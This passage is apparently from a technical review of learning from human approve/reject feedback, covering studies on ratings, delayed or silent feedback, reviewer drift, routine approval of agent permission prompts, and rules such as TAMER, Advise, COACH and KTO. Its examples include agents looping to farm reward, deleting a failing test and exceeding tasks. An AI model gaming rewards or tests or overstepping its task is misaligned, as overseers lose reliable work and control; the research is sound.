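White and colleagues also ran a study with 20 non-experts, who spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and another 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 choices. Each answer conveys at most one bit, so ratings could supply more information in the same time. Agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on choices, or better, and most participants found rating less demanding. Ratings also let a person report that both clips are bad. They are less useful when most clips fall into one class, because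 they don't distinguish between clips in the same class. The researchers suggest starting with ratings and using comparisons for the final refinements. The non-experts had only two classes, so the study did not test whether ordinary users benefit from a finer scale.

### Combining kinds of feedback

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave less uncertainty about the reward than demonstrations or corrections do, although those are richer kinds of feedback. A demonstration shows only that one course of action is at least as good as others from the same starting point, whereas a comparison can link any two courses of action. The proof covers the case where every possible comparison is answered, but a real reviewer answers only a few.

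*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated tasks, most of them about walking or driving. The kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a group of similar situations) and comparisons between two descriptions. A program generated 10,000 examples of each from a known reward. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions usually produced the best agents, but demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. When the researchers added errors, reward models trained on ratings or comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions. Averaging the predictions of all six reward models matched the best single kind in one task, but in another it did no better than the average kind.

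In one of the experiment's tasks, the learned rewards correlated closely with the true reward but the agents performed poorly, while in another the correlation was low and the agents came close to expert level. The similar correlations that Yu and colleagues found for verdicts and scores therefore don't guarantee that both formats would train equally good agents.

### Late answers and silence

The Mechanical Turk workers judged each move before seeing the next one, so it was clear which move an answer referred to. It is less clear when a robot keeps moving or a game keeps running while the person answers. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) simulated an observer whose answer arrived on time in 30% of cases, one step late in 60% and two steps late in 10%. A learner that applied each answer to the latest action would match 70% of the answers to the wrong action. If an agent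 in a maze takes a wrong turn and then turns back, a "no" meant for the wrong turn that arrives one step late would penalize turning back.

Arakawa and colleagues found that ignoring the delay could make feedback harmful to learning. Their method applies each answer to several recent actions, and it worked even though it assumed the wrong distribution of delays. In the records, delayed answers fit the previous action better than the latest one. If the agent can wait, pausing it is simpler than correcting for the delay.

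Sometimes no answer comes at all. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 26 volunteers watched videos of the game Pac-Man and pressed one button for a correct action and another for a bad one. On average, they stayed silent 30% of the time. After an initial round with no instructions about silence, the researchers told half of the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. The volunteers then judged the same videos again, mirrored so that they looked new. A learning agent used the feedback from each condition and played 1,000 games on each of two boards:

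| Feedback | Average score, board 2 | Average score, board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| No instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| "Silence means it could have done better" | 459 | 410 |
| "Silence means no mistake" | 447 | 371 |

Telling people that silence meant approval removed most of the benefit of their feedback on board 3. They were asked to press the "correct" button only when they were sure Pac-Man had taken the best action, so if the learner counts only button presses, many approvals would have gone unrecorded. Fatigue is a less likely explanation, because the volunteers given the opposite instruction also judged the videos a second time, and their feedback was almost as useful as before.

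The meaning of silence can also change during training. Cederborg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people stop giving positive feedback once an agent seems to have learned the task. A learner that treats silence as disapproval would be penalized for succeeding. A developer should at least record whether the reviewer was present and had seen the action.

### Drift and differences between reviewers

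Because the robot's moves were identical in both halves of the study by Yu and colleagues, any systematic change came from the workers. Answers changed significantly between the halves for 15 of the 45 workers who used buttons and 27 of the 45 who used the scale. By a looser measure, which counted even a small shift in a worker's average, 74 of the 90 changed, and 48 of them became more generous. Workers also differed from one another. On average, a button user's pattern of answers differed significantly from those of 58% of the other button users, and a scale user's from those of 84% of the other scale users.

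These figures probably exaggerate how much less stable the scale is. A worker who becomes half a point more generous will change many scores but few verdicts, so a statistical test detects the shift more easily on a scale. The shift still matters if the learner uses the raw numbers, because the worker's higher scores would be mistaken for an improvement in the agent.

Subtracting each reviewer's average score removes some of the difference between strict and generous reviewers, but it works only if they all judge work of similar quality. Someone who receives the hardest tasks will have good reason to give low scores, and the correction would erase that information. Giving all reviewers some of the same items lets the developer tell a strict reviewer from one who was given poor work. During live training, changes in a reviewer's standards are harder to detect because the agent is changing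 too, and people may judge an action against what the agent usually does.

### Routine approval

When requests are frequent, reviewers may approve them without reading. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this doesn't prove that they skip the reading, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

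Approvals of this kind are nearly useless as training data. Suppose that one command in a hundred is dangerous and that reviewers approve every safe one. At the testers' refusal rate, an approval lowers the probability that a command is dangerous only from 1% to 0.87%. A developer who labels every approved command "safe" would teach the agent that most dangerous commands are acceptable.

Programmers' accounts support this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One participant said that having to click every ten seconds to approve actions defeats the purpose of working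 faster.

Frequency is only part of the explanation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the task and 7 went beyond it. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones and 40.3% of the others. Another 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but when people were asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved 66.8% of them.

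Fewer prompts did not make these people stricter. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected, but Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Approving an action beyond the task is not always a mistake. In the group asked to approve or reject every action, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21% allowed it to post publicly that they were away.

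### Designing the question

The first choice is whether to show the reviewer one command, a plan, or a finished piece of work. A command is often hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts show only a raw command on a single line, while file edits and plans get more informative displays. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

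Claude Code users may reject plans more often than commands because a plan is readable and still easy to change. But rejecting a plan doesn't show the learner which part was wrong. Rejecting a command identifies the action but not how far the objection extends. In the failing-test example, a reviewer who refuses to let the agent delete the test might object to losing that file or to any repair that removes tests. Salerno and colleagues recommend giving users separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out an approach.

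Each prompt should contain only one question. "May the agent do this?", "Did I ask for this?" and "Is this good work?" can have different answers, as the call to the airport shows. People also use feedback buttons to encourage a learner, regardless of how good its last action was. Cederborg and colleagues cite a study in which a separate encouragement button reduced this habit. On a scale, naming the classes helps clarify what each answer means. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) gives "bad", "neutral" and "good" as an example.

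An "unsure" button keeps guesses from being recorded as opinions. It should be separate from "about equal", which is a judgment, and from silence, which may mean that nobody looked. People may use the button to avoid deciding. Participants in Yan's study put off the decision in 81% of their rules, so a developer should monitor how often each reviewer picks "unsure".

Repeated items measure consistency, provided that reviewers don't recognise them. Yu and colleagues put 100 clips between the two showings, and Cederborg and colleagues mirrored their videos. If a reviewer's true agreement rate is about 76%, 20 repeated items measure it only to within about 19 percentage points, and getting within 10 takes about 70 items. The direction of the changes helps distinguish random slips, which go both ways, from drift, which goes mostly one way. Repeats don't reveal a reviewer who approves everything,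 because that reviewer is perfectly consistent. To detect this, the developer has to include some items whose right answer is already known, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command.

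## Turning approvals into updates: reward, action value, policy label or advantage

A learning rule turns each of a reviewer's verdicts into a change in the agent's policy, and every such rule depends on an assumption about what the reviewer meant. A "yes" could be a reward that the agent should collect as often as possible, a sample of how this reviewer judges this action, a statement that the action is right, or a remark that the agent is doing better than usual. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) sorts methods mainly by where the feedback enters the learning process: the reward, the estimated action values or the policy. Under different rules, the same verdicts can train one agent to finish a task and another to avoid finishing it.

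### A reward to add up

The simplest rule records a yes as +1, a no as −1 and silence as 0, and passes the number to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. One such algorithm, Q-learning, updates its estimate of an action value after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[f + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here f is the feedback, s′ is the state the action led to, "max" picks the highest action value in that state, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each new result moves the estimate. Because of the term with γ, an action gets credit for later approvals as well as its own.

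This can go badly wrong. Suppose a robot has to walk 19 steps down a corridor to a door. Its trainer says yes to every step forward and says nothing when it steps back. With γ = 0.99, walking straight to the door earns 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99¹⁸ = 17.4, and then the episode ends. Stepping forward and back forever earns

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

The robot therefore gets more reward by never reaching the door. The trainer could prevent this by saying no to every step back, or by giving a reward of about 50 for reaching the door. If the last step earns 1 like the others, the robot reaches the door only if γ is below about 0.62.

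Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such loops positive circuits and argue that human trainers create them easily because they praise more than they criticise. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of them were training Tetris players that could not clear ten lines in a game.

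Knox and Stone first tested the effect of γ on recorded feedback from 19 trainers on the mountain car task, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They trained new agents to maximise the feedback predicted by a model of each trainer. With γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents that failed generally collected more predicted reward than those that succeeded. But the original trainers had been teaching an agent with γ = 0, and they might have given different feedback to one with a higher γ.

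The next experiment removed that weakness by having people train agents live. Mechanical Turk workers taught a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 squares, with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell as γ rose, and the difference in success between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was clear even with only 42 usable trainers. Of the 42 sets of feedback, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. Some trainers adapted to high γ. At 0.99 or above, most gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work.

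Most of the problem went away after a small change to the task, in which reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start instead of ending the task. In the corridor example, a robot that keeps walking to the door then earns 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, twice what it gets for going back and forth. Agents in this second version did about equally well at every γ below 1.

The far-sighted agents were also better at finding new routes to the goal. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route of agents that had learned to reach the goal reliably, 9 of the 19 trained with γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 with γ = 0.9 and none with lower values. This result is the strongest argument for treating approval as a reward to add up, because it shows that a trainer who rewards reaching a goal can get an agent that finds routes the trainer never thought of.

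Knox and Stone could not reproduce this success under more realistic conditions. Their robot had recalculated the value of every square many times per step, which is impossible in a large task. When they made it concentrate on squares it could soon reach, it took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, instead of 70. They suspect that praise made the familiar squares look valuable while the unvisited ones kept their starting value of zero. They recommend that practical systems consider only the immediate reward.

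Designers can also add rewards in a form that prevents an agent from gaining extra reward by going in loops. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the classical result. The designer gives each state s a fixed number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. If the potential at the end of the task is zero, these added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀) on every route from the starting state s₀, whatever its length. They can speed up learning but can't change which policy is best. A trainer who praises forward steps and ignores backward ones isn't following this formula. The guarantee also requires potentials that stay fixed, whereas people's feedback shifts during training.

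People also use rewards to communicate things that no reward formula accounts for. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Participants sent rewards between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to attach a reward to it. Although the instructions described these as feedback messages, 15 of the 18 participants rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it was still on the shelf. No step of the recipe ends with an empty bowl on the shelf, so the researchers concluded that these participants were telling Sophie what to pick up next.

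When a trainer uses a reward as a hint, Q-learning credits it to whatever Sophie has just done. If she has just put down the flour she needed, a hint about the bowl teaches her to put down the flour. Najar and Chetouani report that learning improves significantly when teachers have a separate channel for guidance.

### A prediction of what the reviewer will say

TAMER, which Knox and Stone first described in 2008, drops the sum. It trains a model H(s, a) to predict the feedback a person will give for an action, and always takes the action with the highest prediction. In its simplest form, the update is

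H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[f − H(s, a)]

This is the Q-learning rule with γ set to 0. The prediction moves towards the average of the feedback, or towards the average of recent feedback if α stays fixed. The person is assumed to have already considered the action's consequences, so the agent doesn't look ahead.

In practice, TAMER has three parts. The first deals with reaction time by dividing each piece of feedback among the actions of the last fraction of a second. The second fits the model to those shares, using any standard method for predicting numbers. The third picks the action. Since γ is 0, loops earn nothing extra, and a trainer who gives every action one point too many does no harm, because the ranking of the actions stays the same. (Proposals for safe agents use one-step choice for a different reason, as a limit on what an agent can plan.)

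TAMER works best when the trainer watches closely, knows a good action in every situation and applies a constant standard. Its main drawback is that the trainer has to micromanage. An agent that has learned only which steps earn praise has no goal to guide it when the usual route is closed, and it can't improve on the trainer's idea of a good step.

TAMER becomes awkward when the agent also has an outcome reward. The obvious way to combine them is to choose the action with the highest

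Q(s, a) + βH(s, a)

where Q comes from the outcome reward and β is the weight of the human feedback. In the failing-test example, the designer would have to decide how many passed tests a reviewer's approval is worth. No verdict contains that information, and the best value of β changes with the task and with the reviewer's reliability.

### A label on the action

*Policy Shaping* (2013), by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, avoids this exchange rate by treating feedback as evidence that an action is right or wrong. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that the reviewer knows the right action but that each verdict comes out correctly only with probability C. Before any feedback, an action is as likely to be good as bad. Each approval then multiplies the odds that it is good by C/(1 − C), and each rejection divides them by the same amount. If d is the number of approvals minus the number of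 rejections, the result is

P(good) = Cᵈ/(Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

With C = 0.8, each approval multiplies the odds by 4. Two approvals and no rejections give d = 2, odds of 16 to 1, and P(good) = 0.94. Seven approvals and five rejections give the same result, since only the difference counts. If C = 0.5, the reviewer is guessing and the formula always gives 0.5.

An agent can learn from outcomes and human feedback at the same time. Griffith and colleagues used a version of Q-learning that keeps a range of plausible values for each action. The agent draws a value for every action from these ranges many times, and takes the share of draws in which an action's value is highest as the probability that the action is best. It then multiplies this probability by the one based on human feedback and rescales the products so they add up to 1.

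Suppose the test results give the coding agent a 50% probability of editing the function and a 50% probability of deleting the test. The reviewer has approved editing twice and rejected deleting twice, so the feedback gives probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06. Multiplying the two sources' probabilities for each action gives 0.47 and 0.03, and after rescaling the agent edits 94% of the time. If the test results had favoured deleting by 16 to 1, the two sources would have cancelled out. Multiplication is the correct way to combine two pieces of evidence if they are independent, and it weights each source according to its certainty.

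Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods that turn verdicts into numbers. Reward shaping adds the number to the outcome reward. Action biasing adds it to an action's value only at the moment of choice. Control sharing sometimes lets the feedback choose the action outright. The tasks were small versions of Pac-Man, on a 5 × 5 grid with one ghost, and of Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road on a 4 × 4 grid. A program played the part of the reviewer. The scores below show the reward gained over 300 games compared with the same learner without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible reward:

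| Method | Pac-Man, perfect feedback | Frogger, perfect feedback | Pac-Man, moderate feedback | Frogger, moderate feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

"Perfect" feedback gives a correct verdict on every action, and "moderate" feedback covers half of the actions and is correct 80% of the time. Advise won three of these four comparisons by a wide margin and lost to two other methods in the other. The researchers also tried feedback on only a tenth of the actions, and feedback that was correct 55% of the time. Advise never fell more than 0.01 below the learner without feedback, whereas control sharing fell as low as −2.87. In a larger Frogger game, with 6 × 6 squares and four cars, Advise still helped, while the other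 methods made almost no difference.

The comparison favours Advise in two ways. The simulated reviewer made independent errors at a known rate, as the formula assumes. The other methods also kept the settings that had worked best with perfect feedback, and might have done better if retuned. Still, Advise has the advantage of needing no retuning, only a rough estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 only wasted most of the feedback, and an estimate of 1.0 even sped up learning, though Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lock in a bad policy when feedback is rare.

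In the Pac-Man study by Cederborg and colleagues, an agent using Advise scored higher with feedback from people than with feedback from a simulated teacher that judged the same moves. With the feedback volunteers gave before any instruction about silence, its average score was 18 points higher on one board and 41 higher on the other. The simulated teacher knew one way to win and rejected every move that departed from it, while people accepted several good strategies. Learning also improved when the agent counted silence as approval, but this may not show what people meant by silence. The moves in the videos were better than random, so approving all of them would have helped too.

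Advise suits tasks in which actions are plainly right or wrong, verdicts from different reviewers or occasions are independent, and an outcome reward can decide the cases that feedback leaves open. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on it for feedback from crowds. Its main weakness is that it assumes verdicts are independent. Ten approvals from a reviewer with C = 0.8 give odds of about a million to one in favor of the action, but if the reviewer made all ten because of the same mistaken belief, they provide little more evidence than a single approval.

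### A comparison with what the agent usually does

Treating approval as a reward, a prediction or a label means assuming that an action deserves the same verdict at any stage of training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by having Mechanical Turk workers train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

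The dog wasn't really learning. In its first two walks, it either went straight through the green squares ("bad"), took a safe but long detour ("alright") or took the shortest safe route ("good"). On the third walk, every dog took the detour. The first step of that walk was therefore the same action in the same place for everyone, and only the dog's history differed:

| Behaviour on the first two walks | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
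|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. A learner that treats feedback as a fixed property of the action would average the praise and punishment and lose the information about whether the step was an improvement.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback is close to the advantage, the difference between an action's value and the policy's average. This would explain why trainers praise a mediocre action while the agent is bad but criticise it once the agent improves, and why praise for a good action fades once the agent takes it every time. The experiment supports the general idea that feedback depends on the agent's policy better than it supports the advantage as the exact measure. For a dog that always takes the detour, taking it again has an advantage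 of 0, yet those dogs received −18.3. The advantage would also predict the harshest feedback for the dogs that had been good, but their feedback was no harsher than that for the "alright" dogs. Perhaps people compare the action partly with the dog's habits and partly with the route they asked for, or lose patience with a dog that doesn't improve.

If feedback is an advantage, an agent can use it to change its policy directly. The algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) changes the policy's parameters θ after each action by

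θ ← θ + α·f·∇ln π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives the action, and ∇ln π(a|s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make it more likely. Positive feedback moves them that way and negative feedback moves them back. Ordinary policy-gradient training has the same form, but it has to estimate the advantage from rewards.

MacGlashan and colleagues proved that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the average feedback for each action satisfies

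E[f] = Qπ(s, a) − v(s)

Qπ is the action value under the agent's current policy, and v(s) can be any quantity that is the same for all actions in that state. Adding v(s) does not change the average update because the action probabilities sum to 1, so the effects of giving every action the same extra praise cancel out. The trainer can therefore report either the action value or the advantage. In both cases, the trainer has to estimate the agent's current policy by watching it.

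A button that sends only +1 or −1 meets this condition only roughly. Once the coding agent edits the function almost every time, the advantage of editing is close to zero, but a yes still sends the same +1 as it did at the start. The average verdict can come closer to the advantage if the reviewer is inconsistent about small improvements or stops commenting on them.

The researchers also used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose a movement every 33 milliseconds from camera images. The trainer used a game controller to send +1, +4 or −1. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, each in under two minutes. For one behaviour, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave a +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

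TAMER learned the simple behaviours but not the two that combined several lessons, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and then to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this once, it drove forward. If TAMER had predicted feedback of 5 for staying and 2 for driving, a single +1 with α = 0.8 would have lowered the prediction for staying to 1.8, below the 2 for driving. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

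This comparison is only suggestive. The trainer was one of the researchers and used techniques that COACH was designed for. TAMER also spread each reward only over actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, while a +4 in COACH applied to all earlier actions in the session with almost no loss of strength. That difference alone could explain why only COACH learned from being led to the cylinder.

COACH is most useful when a trainer follows the agent's progress and judges each action against that progress. Unlike TAMER, it has a weakness when the trainer approves everything. The updates then cancel out only on average, so in a short session the agent drifts towards whatever actions it happened to try.

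### Twelve verdicts, four policies

The failing-test example shows how far these rules can diverge. Suppose that asking the user a question returns the agent to the same choice, while the other three actions end the episode. The agent initially deletes the test 70% of the time and takes each of the other actions 10% of the time. Over several episodes, the reviewer gives twelve verdicts, in this order: delete, no; delete, no; rewrite, yes; edit, yes; ask, yes; ask, yes; edit, yes; edit, yes; rewrite, no; ask, no; edit, yes; edit, yes. The reviewer accepted the first rewrite because it was better than deleting the test, and rejected the second because the agent could by then make a small edit.

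| Action | Yes | No | Summed reward, γ = 0.99 | TAMER's prediction | Advise, C = 0.8 | COACH, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the faulty function | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 42% | 92% |
| Ask the user | 2 | 1 | 33 | 0.33 | 34% | 3% |
| Rewrite the module | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 21% | 1% |
| Delete the test | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2% | 3% |

When the agent maximizes summed reward, asking questions becomes a positive circuit, a loop it can repeat to collect more reward. Each question earns 0.33 on average, so with a discount factor of 0.99, asking forever is worth 0.33/(1 − 0.99) = 33, compared with 1 for the edit that would finish the job. TAMER has the same averages but compares actions only by the next verdict it expects, so it always edits.

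Advise gives editing a 99.9% chance of being good, asking 80%, rewriting 50% and deleting 6%. The table rescales these figures to add up to 100%. Editing gets less than half of that total because Advise allows several actions to be good and leaves the choice between them to the outcome reward. Suppose the test results alone would lead the agent to edit, rewrite and delete 30% of the time each and to ask 10% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities by those from Advise and rescaling gives 55% for editing, 27% for rewriting, 15% for asking and 3% for deleting. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues used a stricter version of the formula that assumes only one action is right. With these verdicts, it would give editing 99.5% before the test results are included.

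Of the four, only COACH depends on the agent's policy at the time of each verdict. It stores a preference score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities. A yes raises the chosen action's score by 1 minus its probability and lowers every other action's score by that action's probability. A no does the opposite. The early approval raised the probability of rewriting from 17% to 40%, with most of the increase coming from deleting. The later rejection lowered the probability of rewriting from 10% to 3%, with most of the decrease going to editing. Both verdicts helped, although under Advise they cancel out.

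Whether COACH's answer is better depends on why the reviewer's verdict changed. If the second verdict on rewriting was a mistake, Advise's undecided result is better, because COACH has made a usable action very unlikely after one error. COACH also leaves deleting the test, which the reviewer never approved, slightly more likely than rewriting. An agent that rarely takes an action gets few verdicts on it.

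### What people seem to mean

There is fairly strong evidence that people do not intend their feedback as a reward to be added up. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested whether teachers expect a learner to maximise its reward or to take feedback as a comment on its actions. Two experiments with a virtual animal, one on isolated actions and one on a learner that changed over time, both supported the second idea. Some of the same researchers reached the same view in a later article, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. The rewards for Sophie's empty bowl also fit this view, because they make sense as messages but not as amounts to be added up.

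It is less clear which kind of comment people intend. Research on comparisons offers some support for interpreting approval as an advantage. The usual way to learn from a choice between two clips assumes that people prefer the one with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that they prefer the one with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to the best possible. Suppose two clips both earn −2, but one agent started in a bad position and acted as well as it could, while the other started in a good position and acted badly. The clips have equal total reward, but the first has less regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) concludes that regret is the better model of human preferences.

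Regret compares an action with the best policy, while COACH compares it with what the agent usually does. Under regret, an optimal action scores 0 and any other action scores below 0. Such feedback would be safe to add up, since no loop could earn a positive total. The corridor robot went back and forth because its trainer gave +1, rather than 0, for a merely correct step. But because regret's baseline is fixed, it can't explain why workers praised the dog's detour after bad behaviour and punished it after good behaviour.

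A 2025 survey of robot learning, *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, judges that COACH's moving baseline reflects human feedback more accurately, but it reviews existing work and doesn't test this itself. Much of the newer experimental work can't decide the question, because it uses simulated people, and the designer decides in advance what their feedback means. Metz and colleagues generated feedback from the task's true reward in their main comparison of feedback types, as they note earlier studies did. They also explored ratings based on how far a clip fell short of an expert's behaviour.

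People also change what they mean by their feedback as they see how the learner responds. Sophie's teachers tried attaching rewards to objects and mostly gave up when it made no difference. They also gave more feedback as training went on, apparently because they saw that it was working, which is the opposite of the fading praise assumed in COACH. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) points out that when people and machines work well together, it is often because the people have learned how to deal with the machine.

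Knox and Stone argue that designers should fit the algorithm to the feedback people naturally give. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes the opposite approach, trying to influence people to answer the way the algorithm assumes. A simple way to do this with a yes-or-no button would be to print the question beside it. "Is this action acceptable?" asks for the label that Advise needs, and "Is this better than what the agent usually does?" asks for the comparison that COACH needs.

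## Training language-model agents on accept and reject

TAMER and COACH learned from people who judged single steps. Someone who uses a language model usually judges a whole reply or a block of code, which may run to thousands of tokens, and sees only one version of it. Developers can train a model on these verdicts in three main ways. They can train a classifier to predict whether people will approve a reply, and use the predicted probability as the reward. They can fine-tune the model on a stored collection of approved and rejected replies. Or they can release the model, treat each user's verdict as the reward for what that user saw, and update the policy within hours.

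### Single verdicts and pairs

The usual alternative to single verdicts is the paired preference, in which a person sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Reward models learn from pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each reply a reward r and assumes that

P(person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When a user compares two replies to the same question, only the difference between their rewards matters, so the effects of anything the replies share, such as a hard question or an irritable user, cancel out. A single thumbs down could be due to the reply, the question or the user's mood, and separating these causes requires comparing many verdicts.

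Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single replies instead of pairs. They randomly discarded one reply from each pair in a public preference dataset and labelled the other 1 if the person had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single replies was about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies than one trained on the intact pairs, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 examples. The test favoured single labels, though, because the people whose preferences were used had seen both replies, and the approved and rejected replies answered the same kinds of prompts. Neither condition holds for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings collected from a chatbot's users.

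### Fine-tuning on stored verdicts

A developer with a log of old verdicts can train on it without a separate reward model. The method most often used for pairs is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO (2023). It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of its starting point, called the reference model, and gives each reply y to a prompt x an implied reward:

r(x, y) = ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

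A reply's implied reward measures how much more likely training has made that reply. DPO adjusts the weights to widen the gap between the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected replies.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, adapted the idea to single replies marked good or bad. The initials stand for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses from a reference point. The losses are

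good reply: λ_D[1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

bad reply: λ_U[1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

Training therefore raises r for good replies and lowers it for bad ones. The reference point z₀ estimates how far the whole policy has drifted from the reference model. To compute it, the trainer pairs each prompt with the reply to a different prompt, averages r over these pairs, and uses zero if the average is negative. If the model makes a good reply more likely only through a general change that also makes unrelated replies more likely, z₀ rises too and the loss hardly improves. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad examples count, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off.

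Because σ is flat at both ends, examples far from the reference point have little effect on training. With β = 0.1, a reply whose r is 50 away from z₀ changes the weights only about a fortieth as strongly as one at z₀. For a 500-token reply, r rises by about 50 when each token becomes about 10% more likely. If training has made a reply labelled good much less likely, the label may be wrong, in which case it is better for the example to have little effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO will also neglect examples that are correct but hard to learn.

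KTO's developers expected each single verdict to carry less information than a preference pair, and a larger number of verdicts to compensate. But KTO matched or beat DPO even on the same data. A model fine-tuned on the UltraFeedback preference dataset scored 40.0% on school mathematics problems with DPO and 53.5% with KTO. For KTO, the researchers split each pair into a good and a bad example. When they kept only one reply per prompt, which halved the data, KTO still reached 50.0%. On tests of general knowledge and programming, the two methods scored within a point of each other.

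KTO also works with imbalanced data. It still outperformed DPO when 90% of the good examples were discarded and the remaining ones were weighted 13.33 times as heavily as the bad ones. The paper recommends keeping λ_D·n_D/(λ_U·n_U) between 1 and 1.5, where n_D and n_U are the numbers of good and bad examples and λ_D and λ_U are their weights. If users approve nine actions in ten, this means weighting each rejection six to nine times as heavily as an approval. This weighting corrects for the imbalance but not for approvals that users gave without reading what they approved.

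Contradictory feedback is another reason to prefer KTO. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short edit, 40% prefer a rewrite, and β = 0.1. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that DPO's best policy will still be more likely to produce the rewrite if the reference model was more than (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 times as likely to produce it as the short edit. With equal weights, KTO's best policy always produces the majority's choice. They recommend KTO when the data is binary from the start or the preferences are noisy, and DPO when the preferences are clean and consistent.

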